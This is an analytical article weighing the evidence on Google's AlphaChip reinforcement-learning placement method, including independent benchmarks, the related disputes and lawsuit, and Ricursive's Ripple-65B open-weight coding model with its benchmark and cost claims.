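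AlphaChip works on one block at a time, after engineers have set the block's size and the positions of its inputs and outputs. A commercial tool produces the netlist. Google originally also used a rough placement from that tool to even out the sizes of the standard-cell clusters. Critics suspected that this step gave AlphaChip a head start, but Goldie and colleagues say that it was unnecessary and that Google has since dropped it.

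After AlphaChip places the macros, another program shifts them slightly to line up with the power grid. A commercial EDA tool then locks the macros in place, places the millions of real standard cells, and estimates the timing, power and area.

AlphaChip as described in 2021 could not flip a macro to bring its connections closer to the parts they lead to. For the first TPU that used its layouts, Google added simulated annealing, an older method that makes random changes, keeping all that improve the layout and sometimes one that makes it worse. This shortened the wires by about 1% on average and brought the total time to about eight hours per block. Google later replaced the annealing with a simpler program that takes a few minutes.

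Before the block could be manufactured, Google sent the design to another company, which built the clock network, laid the final wires and fixed the last timing problems.

### AlphaChip and Ricursive

It is unclear how much of AlphaChip is still in use at Ricursive. Google has published most of the code and a trained model, so Ricursive and other companies could build on them.

The main model behind Ricursive's platform is different from AlphaChip. Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* says that a proprietary language model, trained from scratch by the company, powers its chip design platform. A language model works with text, including code, whereas AlphaChip's network takes a graph and outputs positions on a grid. The language model could run a placement program like AlphaChip as one of its tools, but that is only a possibility.

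In 2020, Mirhoseini and colleagues proposed extending their approach to architecture, logic design, synthesis and verification, with models that improve as they work on more designs. Ricursive now has the same goal.

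## Does AlphaChip beat other ways of placing components?

AlphaChip does not beat the best alternatives on public chip designs. In the most thorough independent test, a commercial tool needed less wire than AlphaChip in all nine comparisons and took at most two hours, while AlphaChip took days. AlphaChip's developers say it beats human engineers and commercial tools on Google's own TPU blocks. That may be true, but Google has not released the blocks, so nobody outside the company can check. The disagreement has led to a lawsuit and to investigations by two scientific publishers.

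### The results in *Nature*

The 2021 *Nature* paper compared AlphaChip's layouts of five TPU blocks with layouts by human engineers and by RePlAce, an academic program from UC San Diego. RePlAce treats components like electric charges that push each other apart, and moves them all at once. The paper's main table covers wirelength, area, power and timing, among other measures. For timing, it gives worst negative slack, which is how late the slowest signal arrives, and total negative slack, which adds up how late all the late signals are.

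The results were mixed, with different methods ahead on different measures and blocks. The paper's abstract called AlphaChip's layouts "superior or comparable" to human ones in all key metrics, a claim that relies on "comparable" to cover the results where AlphaChip was not ahead.

Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher and former University of Michigan professor, is the most persistent critic of Google's paper. His *The False Dawn* (2023) argues that Google's method lags behind human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software. The journal version, *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), lists several problems with the table. Five blocks are very few for measures as noisy as timing, and Google's paper has no significance tests. It also doesn't say who the human engineers were or how hard they tried. It compares AlphaChip with simulated annealing,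 but not on the final chip measures.

Comparing one layout per method is weak evidence of which method has better timing, because AlphaChip's results vary widely between runs. When Cheng and colleagues at UC San Diego trained it from scratch nine times on the same design, total negative slack ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds.

Markov also argues that Google handicapped RePlAce by giving it clusters of standard cells, although RePlAce's developers built it to move millions of separate cells. Goldie and colleagues reply that they corresponded at length with Andrew Kahng, a senior developer of RePlAce, to get the settings right.

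### The tests at UC San Diego

Kahng wrote the commentary that introduced the paper in *Nature* and urged others to replicate the results. He then tried to do so with Chung-Kuan Cheng and three younger colleagues. Cheng and Kahng both helped create RePlAce, a rival method, although it did not come first in their tests.

Their first study, *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), found that both simulated annealing and a commercial tool from Cadence generally did better than AlphaChip. The study used Google's released code and the group's own reconstruction of the missing parts. The weights in the proxy cost were also uncertain, because the released code used 0.5 for congestion and 1 for density instead of the paper's 0.01, and Google engineers advised the group to change them again.

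Patrick Madden of Binghamton University added the group's results to a comparison of placement programs that he has kept for more than 20 years. *Updates Spark Uproar*, in Communications of the ACM, reports his averages for 18 chips. Wirelength was 1.01 and 1.04 times RePlAce's for two versions of a Taiwanese program, 1.17 times for simulated annealing and 1.35 times for AlphaChip. These figures probably understate AlphaChip's performance, because they come from runs without pre-training and the UC San Diego group later dropped its oldest test circuits as out of date.

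The group then did a much larger study, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025. It used three open-source designs: Ariane, with 133 macros; BlackParrot, a four-core processor with 220; and MemPool Group, with 324. The researchers built each design in three manufacturing technologies, for nine cases in total. The 45- and 7-nanometre technologies are open to researchers, and the third is a commercial 12-nanometre process.

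They ran AlphaChip both from scratch and starting from the model that Google had pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. They compared it with simulated annealing, RePlAce, Cadence's macro placer, and human experts from IBM, ETH Zurich and UC San Diego. Every layout then went through the same Cadence software for cell placement, clock wiring, routing and final repairs. The *Nature* table reported results from an earlier stage, after approximate routing.

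The table shows the length of the routed wires, in metres for the 45 nm and 7 nm rows. The 12 nm rows are relative to pre-trained AlphaChip because the researchers had to protect the factory's data.

| Design | AlphaChip from scratch | AlphaChip pre-trained | Annealing | RePlAce | Cadence | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 45 nm | 4.65 | 5.00 | 3.98 | 5.13 | 4.06 | 4.68 |
| BlackParrot, 45 nm | 47.8 | 33.2 | 28.9 | 26.9 | 23.1 | 25.9 |
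| MemPool Group, 45 nm | 119.6 | 112.5 | 115.2 | 113.3 | 102.9 | 107.6 |
| Ariane, 7 nm | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.18 |
| BlackParrot, 7 nm | 11.4 | 8.9 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| MemPool Group, 7 nm | failed | 27.2 | 26.9 | 26.2 | 23.3 | 24.6 |
| Ariane, 12 nm (relative) | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 0.84 | 1.04 |
| BlackParrot, 12 nm (relative) | 1.19 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
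| MemPool Group, 12 nm (relative) | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Cadence's tool had the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases, and annealing had the shortest in the other. The Cadence layouts used 9% to 34% less wire than those from pre-trained AlphaChip. Annealing and the human experts each beat pre-trained AlphaChip in seven cases, and RePlAce beat it in six.

The gaps in power were much smaller. On BlackParrot at 45 nm, pre-trained AlphaChip used 43% more wire than Cadence but only 3% more power, and its power use was never more than about 9% higher.

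AlphaChip and annealing were also closer on timing. Pre-trained AlphaChip had less total negative slack than annealing in five of the nine cases, according to the study's table (six according to its text). The human layouts had less than pre-trained AlphaChip in all nine.

Annealing did better even on proxy cost, AlphaChip's own objective. It had the lowest proxy cost of any method in six of the nine cases, and AlphaChip had the lowest in the other three. To check that this was not luck, the researchers repeated the 7 nm Ariane test with different random starting points. Ten annealing runs averaged 11% less wire than nine AlphaChip runs from scratch, a gap several times larger than the variation between runs.

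AlphaChip also needed far more computing. On BlackParrot at 45 nm, the pre-trained version ran for 64 hours. If one GPU counts as ten ordinary processors, as in the *Nature* paper, that run used about 21,500 processor-hours, compared with about 900 for annealing and fewer than three for Cadence. The human experts took less than 12 hours per design, far less than the several weeks per block in Google's 2020 paper, but they did not have to deal with the changing requirements of a real project.

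### The objections to the tests

Goldie and colleagues published their objections to the 2023 study in November 2024. Cheng and colleagues designed the larger study partly to answer those objections, and now list every one as fully addressed. That seems right for most of them, but not for those about pre-training and the choice of designs.

The UC San Diego group did not pre-train AlphaChip in its 2023 study. Goldie and colleagues compare this to testing AlphaGo without first training it on any games of Go. The group had followed Google's own instructions, which reported good results without pre-training.

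The new results support the objection. On BlackParrot, AlphaChip used 31% less wire at 45 nm and 22% less at 7 nm when it started from Google's pre-trained model than when it was trained from scratch. Pre-training also let it finish a design with 532 macros, which it had failed to do when trained from scratch. Even so, pre-trained AlphaChip used more wire than each of the four competitors on every version of BlackParrot.

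The UC San Diego group also pre-trained its own model on seven variants of Ariane, made by flipping the design and shifting its inputs and outputs. This model got worse proxy costs than Google's. But Google pre-trains AlphaChip on 20 different blocks from the same family of chips, and seven variants of one processor are a poor substitute. The group had no such collection, so its tests can't rule out that AlphaChip does better when pre-trained on one.

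The *Nature* paper used 16 GPUs and 512 processes that generated practice layouts. The 2023 study used 8 GPUs and 26 processes. The update kept the 8 GPUs but used 256 processes, and Cheng and colleagues cite a paper by Google researchers in which 8 GPUs were enough for the recommended settings. They also let AlphaChip run much longer than the six hours in the *Nature* paper. Running eight GPUs for 64 hours uses 512 GPU-hours, more than five times the 96 that Google allowed for fine-tuning. Too little computing power is therefore no longer a convincing explanation for the results.

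Goldie and colleagues noticed that all four of the 2023 runs with published training curves were still improving or had gone wrong when they stopped. The update doubled the recommended length of training and restarted failed runs at least twice, except for one that the group abandoned after three shorter attempts. Some runs still failed. On one design, one run worked and another failed with the same machine, settings and random seed.

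The 2023 study used older 45 nm and 12 nm designs, whereas Google works at 7 nm and below. At these smaller sizes, factories often print a single layer in several steps, which makes wiring problems appear at lower density.

Cheng and colleagues responded by adding to their tests a 7 nm technology and the one 7 nm design that Google has made public, a version of Ariane. On that design, pre-trained AlphaChip got a better proxy cost than in Google's own published run (0.761 compared with 0.787), so the group was evidently running it correctly. By a standard estimate, annealing's layout still needed 14% less wire than AlphaChip's, and Cadence's needed 21% less. When the researchers joined four copies of the design into one with 532 macros, AlphaChip took 189 hours, while annealing took ten hours and found a layout with 12% less wire.

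This answers much, but not all, of the objection. Google's file lacks the information needed for full routing and timing, and the other 7 nm technology is an academic model rather than a real factory process. No outside group has measured the final timing and power of AlphaChip's layouts on a modern commercial design.

Goldie and colleagues consider it unfair to compare a 2020 method with commercial software released years later, which could have built on their work. Cheng and colleagues therefore tried three versions of Cadence's tool, the oldest from 2019, on the 7 nm Ariane design. The 2019 version needed 13% less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip. AlphaChip had slightly less total negative slack than all three versions, but the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

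**Starting positions.** Critics complained that the *Nature* paper had not mentioned the rough placement Google used to group the standard cells. The 2023 study found that this placement shortened the wires by up to 10%. Goldie and colleagues said the test was contrived because it placed all the components on a single point instead of leaving the step out. Their own test on a TPU block found no benefit from the rough placement, and the UC San Diego update, which used newer code, found none either. Google should have disclosed the step, but the step probably does not explain AlphaChip's results.

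Cheng and colleagues checked whether layouts with a better proxy cost are also better after routing. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. For 30 layouts of the 7 nm Ariane, the correlation was 0.40 for wirelength, 0.32 for power and 0.09 for total negative slack.

Goldie and colleagues reply that weak correlations are common in machine learning, and that language models also learn from a noisy signal. They also criticised the 2023 version of this test for leaving out layouts with a high proxy cost. The update leaves them out too, which tends to make correlations look weaker. But engineers have to choose between good layouts, and among those the proxy cost hardly helps with timing.

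### Markov's critique and the ACM's notice

Markov compared the *Nature* paper with the 2023 UC San Diego study and an unpublished study by other Google researchers, but ran no new experiments. He concluded that errors in the Google team's work and reporting had substantially undermined the paper's integrity. He also accused the team of cherry-picking and misreporting. He thought test data had probably leaked into the training data, but says nobody can check this without Google's blocks.

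Goldie and colleagues deny all of this. They also say Markov didn't disclose that he co-wrote the unpublished Google study or that he had a senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing software. If so, his article is less independent than it looks, because it presents agreement between separate groups as a reason to trust the conclusions.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which published the article, has since added an expression of concern. In it, the ACM announces an investigation into "the content and transparency of disclosure" but does not say the article is wrong. The ACM's decision will not affect the wirelengths measured at UC San Diego, which do not depend on Markov.

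### The internal study and the lawsuit

The unpublished study came from a group that included Satrajit Chatterjee, a Google engineer who had reviewed the AlphaChip work. The group improved the *Nature* paper's simulated annealing by allowing more kinds of moves and using better starting layouts. It compared the methods on 17 public circuits from IBM and on 20 TPU blocks. According to Markov, AlphaChip's wires were about 20% longer on the public circuits, and pre-training made little difference on the TPU blocks.

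Google refused to let the group publish. An internal committee decided that the experiments did not support the conclusions. Goldie and colleagues say they gave the committee short scripts with which AlphaChip beat the improved annealing, and that they still don't know how the group got its numbers. Cheng and colleagues later wrote their own version of the improved annealing, and it did well against AlphaChip, which supports at least that part of the group's study.

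Google dismissed Chatterjee in March 2022, and he sued for wrongful termination in California. He alleged fraud and scientific misconduct in the AlphaChip research. He also alleged that Google had obtained better results with commercial tools before it submitted the paper, and that people who worked under Jeff Dean, a co-author, had led the committee.

Goldie and Mirhoseini rejected the allegations. They and Dean cite a Google investigator's sworn statement that Chatterjee said he suspected fraud but had no evidence of it.

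The court refused Google's request to dismiss the case, ruling that Chatterjee had plausibly alleged retaliation. It did not decide whether the research was sound.

### *Nature*'s investigation

On 20 September 2023, *Nature* added a note to the paper warning that critics had questioned its performance claims and that the editors were investigating. The next day it retracted Kahng's commentary, as Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023) reported. Kahng had changed his assessment after learning more about Google's methods.

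The investigation ended well for Google. In an April 2024 message quoted by Goldie and colleagues, a senior *Nature* editor wrote that there was "little that actually needs correcting" and proposed an addendum. *Nature* published the addendum in September 2024 and removed the warning. The addendum describes the rough starting placement and other details the paper had left out, and adds a test on one more TPU block. Markov replied that a single secret block proves nothing and that the main concerns remained.

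*Nature*'s decision is good evidence that its editors did not find misconduct. It is not evidence of whether AlphaChip is better than a commercial tool, and the addendum has no public benchmark that would show this.

### What does Google's own use show?

The strongest evidence for AlphaChip is a blind test that Google ran in May 2020, which Goldie and colleagues describe in a footnote. For each of 20 TPU blocks, the engineer responsible ranked anonymous layouts by their final measurements, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 to 4 with three ties, and another by 15 to 1 with four ties. It also produced the best layout more often than the human experts did.

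If AlphaChip and the first tool were equally good, a result of 13 to 4 or better would happen by chance only about once in 40 tests. The test also used the kind of blocks that AlphaChip was made for. But Google has not published the measurements, the blocks or the settings of the commercial tools, and the developers say that licence terms stop them from naming the tools. Chatterjee alleged the opposite result in his complaint.

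The second kind of evidence is that Google puts AlphaChip's layouts into real chips. Goldie and colleagues give these numbers:

| Chip | Date | AlphaChip layouts |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | August 2020 | 10 |
| TPU v5p | September 2021 | 15 |
| Trillium (sixth-generation TPU) | October 2022 | 25 |
| Axion (a general-purpose processor) | March 2024 | 7 |

The dates for the TPUs are tape-out dates. Goldie and colleagues say that the share of TPU blocks with AlphaChip layouts and AlphaChip's lead over human experts both grew with each tape-out.

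Markov suggests that Google may simply be using its own product where it does little harm, since many blocks don't limit the speed of a chip. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, because TPUs are a multi-billion-dollar project. They say it took a long time to win the TPU team's trust, even after AlphaChip's layouts measured better than those of human experts. Their answer is persuasive up to a point, since it is hard to see why chip engineers would keep accepting worse layouts through three generations to protect a research paper.

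Google's use of AlphaChip therefore shows that its layouts are good enough to manufacture and that Google's engineers often prefer them to the alternatives they have, but not how good those alternatives are. Suppose a chip has 100 blocks, and engineers try four equally good methods on each block and keep the best layout. Each method would supply about 25 layouts, so the chip would use all four methods even though none is better than the others. To know whether AlphaChip adds anything, we would need to know how much worse the chip would be without it, or with well-tuned annealing in its place.

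Outside Google, the best-known user is the Taiwanese chip company MediaTek. One of its senior vice presidents said in September 2024 that the company had extended AlphaChip to speed up the development of its most advanced chips. Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* also mentions MediaTek's plans. MediaTek has no obvious reason to promote Google's research, so its interest is some evidence in AlphaChip's favor. But "extended" means that MediaTek changed the method, and its announcement didn't compare the method with other tools.

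### Have newer methods done better?

RL may still be useful for placement despite AlphaChip's poor results on public designs. In April 2026, Chen and colleagues tested two newer RL methods, MaskPlace and EfficientPlace, and their own method, which learns from expert layouts, but they did not test AlphaChip.

On seven designs from a 2015 contest that were not used to train their reward model, the better version of their method needed about 15% less wire on average than DREAMPlace, a fast open-source program that does not use RL, and had far less congestion. On a second set of five designs, DREAMPlace used less wire but had slightly worse timing.

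Chen and colleagues' method did less well against people. On the contest design they used for training, its layout had 122 metres of wire, compared with 108 for the expert layout and 139 for MaskPlace. It came close to the expert after learning from 50 expert-level layouts of that same design. The paper does not compare the method with a commercial macro placer, which was the hardest competitor for AlphaChip.

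Thomas Andersen, who runs AI and machine learning at the chip-design software company Synopsys, is more sceptical. He said in 2026 that attempts to improve core EDA algorithms with RL had not "really panned out". Synopsys has an interest in saying so, but it would also have a strong interest in using RL if it worked. Andersen's remark covers only the algorithms inside the tools, not other uses of AI in chip design.

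### A test that would settle it

A fair test would use about 20 modern blocks that none of the methods had seen. AlphaChip's developers would pre-train it as they thought best, on other blocks of the same kind. Specialists would run the commercial tools and the annealing, and experienced engineers would make their own layouts within a fixed time. An independent group would route every layout with the same software and measure its wirelength, power and timing without knowing which method produced it. Because the results are noisy, each program would need several runs per block.

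The test should report the computing time for each method, with pre-training listed separately. It should also include a round in which annealing gets as much computing as AlphaChip. Otherwise, AlphaChip might win only because Google used more computing power.

Cost is not a serious obstacle. Cheng and colleagues estimate that their AlphaChip setup costs about $33 an hour to rent. At 64 hours per run, five runs on each of 20 blocks would cost about $210,000, plus pre-training. Secrecy is a harder problem, but the UC San Diego group dealt with it for the 12 nm process by publishing ratios instead of raw numbers, and Google could do the same for old TPU blocks.

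Google could also take a much easier first step by running its best version of AlphaChip on BlackParrot and MemPool Group and publishing the positions of the macros. Anyone with the right software could then measure the layouts without knowing how they were made. Madden told Communications of the ACM in 2023 that the field has public benchmarks so that companies can compare results while keeping their methods secret. The magazine asked Google for benchmark results in 2024 and did not get any. That December its editor-in-chief, James Larus, invited Dean and his co-authors to submit their technical reply for peer review, but Google has still not published a comparison on the standard public benchmarks.

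If AlphaChip won on the public designs, that would overturn most of the evidence against it. If it lost, it might still do better on TPUs, where Google has 20 or more similar blocks for it to learn from, and only the full test could show whether it does.

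## What has Ricursive built since the round?

In November 2026 Ricursive released Ripple-65B Preview, a language model that is good at programming and that anyone can download. The company says a private version of it powers its chip design platform. The announcement includes no chip, customer or measurements of a finished design, so outsiders can judge Ricursive's work on language models but not yet how well its platform designs chips.

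### The planned product

Many chip companies, including Nvidia, are "fabless", meaning they design chips but pay another company to make them. Goldie and Mirhoseini want their customers to be "designless" as well, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, the page for a podcast interview with them. Any company could then have its own chip without employing a design team.

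According to Sequoia's page about the company, the client chooses the trade-offs, such as accepting a slower chip that uses less power, and Ricursive delivers a design that is ready to build. The platform is supposed to design the chip, verify it and bring it to design closure, which covers nearly everything between the requirements and tape-out.

The possible savings are large. Sequoia Capital says that designing a 5-nanometre chip costs $450 million to $500 million on average, and that 50–70% of design costs are human labour. On those figures, labour costs $225 million to $350 million per chip. A customer would save less, because Ricursive would charge for the design and somebody would still have to write the chip's software.

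Somebody would also have to write the specification. A client with no chip engineers could specify the wrong chip and receive it, because verification would not catch the mistake. The contract would need to settle who pays for new masks if the first chips don't work. Companies can already hire outside help with custom chips, as OpenAI did with Broadcom, so Ricursive has to be much faster or cheaper than the existing services.

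If design took weeks, a company could also develop a model and its chip in parallel, each to suit the other, as Radical Ventures hopes. Today, model developers have to use chips that engineers began designing years earlier.

It is unclear how close the platform is to this. Ricursive said in December 2025 that it would use part of its seed money to reach its first customers. The Ripple announcement doesn't mention any, but Ricursive may have some by now that it hasn't named, since chip companies have good reasons to keep a supplier secret.

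### The release of Ripple

Ricursive released Ripple on 4 November 2026, according to *Ripple-65B Preview* (2026) from the software directory TrustList. Goldie had said in January that the company might later train its own models.

Ripple is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters, the numbers a neural network adjusts during training. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets people use it commercially, modify it and redistribute it, as Le Fil IA's *Ripple-65B Preview* (2026) explains. It can handle up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once.

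Ricursive Intelligence calls Ripple a "general-purpose variant" of its internal model. It doesn't explain how the two differ, and the difference could be large. For example, the internal model may have had extra training on RTL code or EDA tool output.

Ricursive's announcement doesn't describe any safety testing either. Such testing is especially important for an open-weight model, because the developer can't withdraw it once people have copies, and users can train away any safeguards.

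### Why is the model dense?

Ripple is a dense model, meaning it uses all of its 65 billion parameters for every token. Most large open-weight models are now mixtures of experts, which use only part of the network for each token. The dense design is a little surprising because Mirhoseini has worked on mixtures of experts.

Inkling 2 Small, a mixture-of-experts model from the American company Thinking Machines, is a useful comparison. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives its size and price, and TrustList gives Ripple's price on the hosting service OpenRouter. The memory and arithmetic figures are calculated from the models' sizes, counting two arithmetic operations per active parameter.

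| | Ripple-65B Preview | Inkling 2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 65 billion | 594 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 65 billion | 17 billion |
| Memory for parameters, at 16 bits each | 130 GB | 1,188 GB |
| Memory for parameters, at 4 bits each | 33 GB | 297 GB |
| Operations per token generated | about 130 billion | about 34 billion |
| Price per million output tokens | $0.60 | $1.00 |

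Ripple needs about a ninth of the memory but nearly four times as much arithmetic per token. O'Shei (2026), in *Dense 65B models challenge MoE on agentic coding*, argues that this suits companies that want to run coding agents on their own machines, because a model with hundreds of billions of parameters needs a complicated cluster of machines. He is probably right about the hardware. He also expects a dense model to be faster, but that depends on which model it is compared with. A mixture of experts that fits on the same machine computes less and reads less from memory for each token.

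Ricursive makes a similar claim about Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small computer with plenty of computing power but slow memory. A compressed copy of Ripple should fit on it, but Inkling 2 Small would not. However, slow memory is a disadvantage for a dense model, because when a model writes for a single user, the computer normally has to read every active parameter from memory for each new token.

The stronger argument for the dense design is that it made training simpler. A mixture of experts has to send each token to the right parts of the network, often on different GPUs, which makes it harder to keep all the GPUs busy. Ricursive reports 40% utilisation throughout training, meaning that its GPUs did useful arithmetic at 40% of their maximum speed. It reached this without writing special low-level code or reducing numerical precision. For a small team, simpler training is a sensible trade for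 more arithmetic per token.

The network is narrow and deep, with 80 layers that each represent a token as 5,120 numbers. Attention layers combine information from different tokens. A global layer can use the whole text, which takes a lot of computation when the text is long, while a sliding-window layer uses only nearby tokens. Ricursive gave Ripple more attention heads (units that each capture different relationships between tokens) because it expected them to improve reasoning. To offset the added computation, it used sliding windows in a larger share of the layers and shortened the window.

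### Small experiments before the main run

Ricursive trained Ripple on 12 trillion tokens, or about 185 per parameter. A mistake in the recipe for a run of that size would be expensive, so the company first tested its ideas on a "ladder" of small models. It trained models of increasing size with the same recipe and measured how quickly they improved with more computing power. A change that improved the whole trend should help the large model too.

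Ricursive started from the ladder for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit. It changed the batch size and learning rate, how the network grows with scale, and several parts of the attention layers. Finally, it switched to its own training data, which contained much more code.

Ricursive measured progress by cross-entropy loss on a collection of code:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ

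Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability is always 0.5, and 0.51 if it is always 0.6.

With all the changes combined, a model of about 4 billion parameters needed up to 16 times less computing power than the Olmo 3 recipe to reach the same loss on code, which is the source of Ricursive's "16x less compute" figure.

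The figure is plausible but easy to misread. It measures the gain over Olmo 3, which was the starting point, not the best competing recipe for code. Some of the gain must also come from training on more code, which may have made the model worse at other things. Ricursive gives only the combined figure in its text, so it is hard to say how much came from better engineering.

Ripple is also 16 times larger than the 4-billion-parameter models. Ricursive expects the advantage to grow with size because its trend line is steeper than Olmo 3's. But its own experiments show that results from small models don't always hold at larger sizes. Splitting the main path through the network into two streams helped the smaller models but not the 4-billion-parameter one, so Ricursive dropped the change. An extra normalisation step made no difference to the smaller models but helped from 4 billion parameters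 upwards. The saving at full size is unknown without a 65-billion-parameter model trained on the Olmo 3 recipe for comparison.

### Learning from 1.4 million attempts

After pretraining, a model can continue a text but isn't yet very good at long tasks. Ricursive fine-tuned Ripple on examples of good work, then used RL, as Goldie and Mirhoseini did with AlphaChip. Each of Ripple's attempts was a task in a simulated environment instead of a chip layout.

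Ricursive generated its own tasks and examples instead of buying them. It matched the tasks to what the model could already do and added harder ones as the model improved. The model learns little from a task it always solves or always fails, because every attempt gets the same reward and the rewards therefore don't indicate which choices were better.

One of Ricursive's methods, truncated importance sampling, corrects for differences between the model that made an attempt and the model in training. These can drift apart because they run on different software or because training has moved on. The method weights each token by

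w = min(p_train / p_generate, C)

where the two probabilities come from the two versions of the model and C is a cap. Suppose a token had a probability of 1% when the model generated it and has 3% in the training software. The ratio is 3, but with a cap of 2 the token counts only twice, so a few unusual tokens can't dominate the update. Ricursive also used a penalty that grows with the length of an attempt, which discourages the model from rambling.

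The RL stage took 1.4 million attempts. Ricursive says this is about 70 times fewer than for Reflection Beam, an open-weight model from the American company Reflection AI. That implies nearly 100 million attempts for Beam. The difference is impressive if the attempts are comparable, but they may differ in length and difficulty. Ricursive also says Ripple was already strong before RL, and a model that starts better needs fewer attempts to reach the same score.

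### How good is the score?

Ripple scored 80.52 on TerminalBench 2.1, which gives an AI agent tasks such as repairing broken software or setting up a server. The agent works in a command-line terminal, where it can write programs and run commands, and automatic checks decide whether it succeeded.

Ricursive says this is the best result for a US open-weight model. It reports results of 80.1 for Reflection Beam (501 billion parameters), 76.4 for Meta's Muse Spark Open (816 billion), 63.8 for Thinking Machines' first Inkling (975 billion) and 56.4 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra (550 billion).

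Ripple's 0.42-point lead over Beam is too small to matter. Version 2.0 of the test has 89 tasks. If version 2.1 has the same number, with three attempts at each, the scores would fit 215 successes for Ripple and 214 for Beam out of 267 attempts. With so few tasks, the standard error of a score near 80% can be as high as four points. Even an effective tie is a good result for Ripple, because it has about an eighth as many parameters as Beam.

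The comparison leaves out Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which has well under half of Ripple's parameters, scores 73.0 on the same test, according to Le Fil IA's *RadixArk lance DaisyRose-27B, un modèle de 27 milliards de paramètres* (2026). DaisyRose-27B, a version of Qwen that RadixArk improved using only RL, scored 75.5 about two weeks after Ripple came out. Ripple scores higher than both, but small models that do well on this test are no longer unusual.

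TerminalBench 2.1 is also getting old. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, lists it as a legacy test on its methods page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and uses version 4.0 instead. The newer versions are far harder. Qwen3.8-27B scores 73.0 on version 2.1 but 5.6 on version 4.1, and DaisyRose scores 75.5 and 12.0. Ricursive's announcement gives no score for Ripple on any later version, where the differences between models might be larger.

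Thinking Machines announced Inkling 2 Small at almost the same time as Ripple. Ripple trails it on other benchmarks, according to Le Fil IA's summary of an article in The Decoder. Artificial Analysis gave Inkling 2 Small 31 points on its general index and 13% on TerminalBench 4.0, where Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 30% at a medium setting. It didn't include Ripple in that comparison. Thinking Machines had not yet released Inkling 2 Small's weights at that point, so the model didn't count as open-weight.

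### Did it really cost $32 million?

Ricursive says it spent $32 million developing and training Ripple, including small experiments, synthetic data, debugging and the final run. A rough calculation supports this figure.

Training a dense model takes about six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 65 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations

Ricursive trained on Nvidia hardware but hasn't said which GPUs it used. If they were H100s, each could do at most about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, or about 396 trillion at 40% utilisation. At that rate, the run would take about 3.3 million GPU-hours, which is 33 days on 4,096 GPUs.

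The hourly prices in the table are assumptions, and the second GPU, the B200, is a newer and faster one.

| GPU | Speed at 40% utilisation (operations per second) | GPU-hours | Assumed price per hour | Cost of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 396 trillion | 3.3 million | $2–3 | $6.6–9.9 million |
| B200 | 900 trillion | 1.4 million | $4–6 | $5.8–8.7 million |

The final pretraining run therefore probably cost between $6 million and $10 million. H100s would have to cost nearly $10 an hour for that run alone to use up the $32 million.

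The RL stage probably took much less GPU time than pretraining. If an attempt averaged 100,000 tokens, which is a guess, all 1.4 million attempts would total 140 billion tokens, or about 1% of the pretraining total. Generating text uses GPUs less efficiently than training does, and long attempts need extra computing for attention, so RL probably took more than 1% of the GPU time that pretraining did. But the share would have to be many times higher to change that conclusion.

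That leaves more than $20 million for everything else. Experiments, failed runs and synthetic data could easily cost that much, so $32 million is believable. Ricursive calls the total the "full R&D cost" but doesn't list salaries, so it is unclear exactly what the total covers. It leaves out what others spent on the open research that Ricursive built on, including the Olmo ladder.

The claim that Ripple cost one-tenth as much as the previous leader is much weaker. Ricursive bases it on Reflection's reported commitment to pay $150 million a month for computing at SpaceX's Colossus data centre, and on Reflection's statement that Beam took four weeks to pretrain and four more to finish. Two months at that rate is $300 million, and Ripple's $32 million is about 11% of that.

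The one-tenth figure assumes that Reflection was already paying the full amount and used all the computing for Beam. If half of it went to other work, Beam would have cost about $150 million, and Ripple about a fifth of that. The comparison could also overstate Ripple's relative cost, because Ricursive's figure includes earlier experiments while the estimate for Beam covers only the two months of training. Ripple probably cost much less than Beam, but "one-tenth" is a guess based on what Reflection may have spent.

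Ricursive also compares its $32 million with the more than $100 million that OpenAI spent on GPT-4 and the billions that Anthropic's chief executive predicted for later models. Ripple should cost less than those models, because it leads one category on one test, while OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to build the best model in the world.

### What does a coding score say about designing chips?

Programming skill is useful for chip design because engineers write RTL and verification tests as code and control most EDA tools with scripts. An agent that can run a program in a terminal, read the error message and fix the problem could do the same with a simulator. The agent would also be working on RTL and verification, which take much longer than placement.

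But chip design differs from software tasks in ways that TerminalBench doesn't cover. RTL code describes circuits that all work at the same time, and correct code can still produce a chip that is too slow or uses too much power. Mistakes also add up over many tasks. A model that gets each of ten independent tasks right 80% of the time gets all ten right only about 11% of the time. Developers can fix software bugs after release, but a bug in a chip may require a respin.

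Slow feedback is probably the biggest obstacle to using Ricursive's training method on chips. A program's tests often finish in seconds or minutes, which makes 1.4 million attempts practical. If each attempt needed one hour of simulation or layout software, the same number would take 160 years on one machine. At 72 hours, the longest evaluation time in the AlphaChip work, it would take about 11,500 years. Ricursive could run thousands of machines at once, but it would need licences for the commercial tools on all of them.

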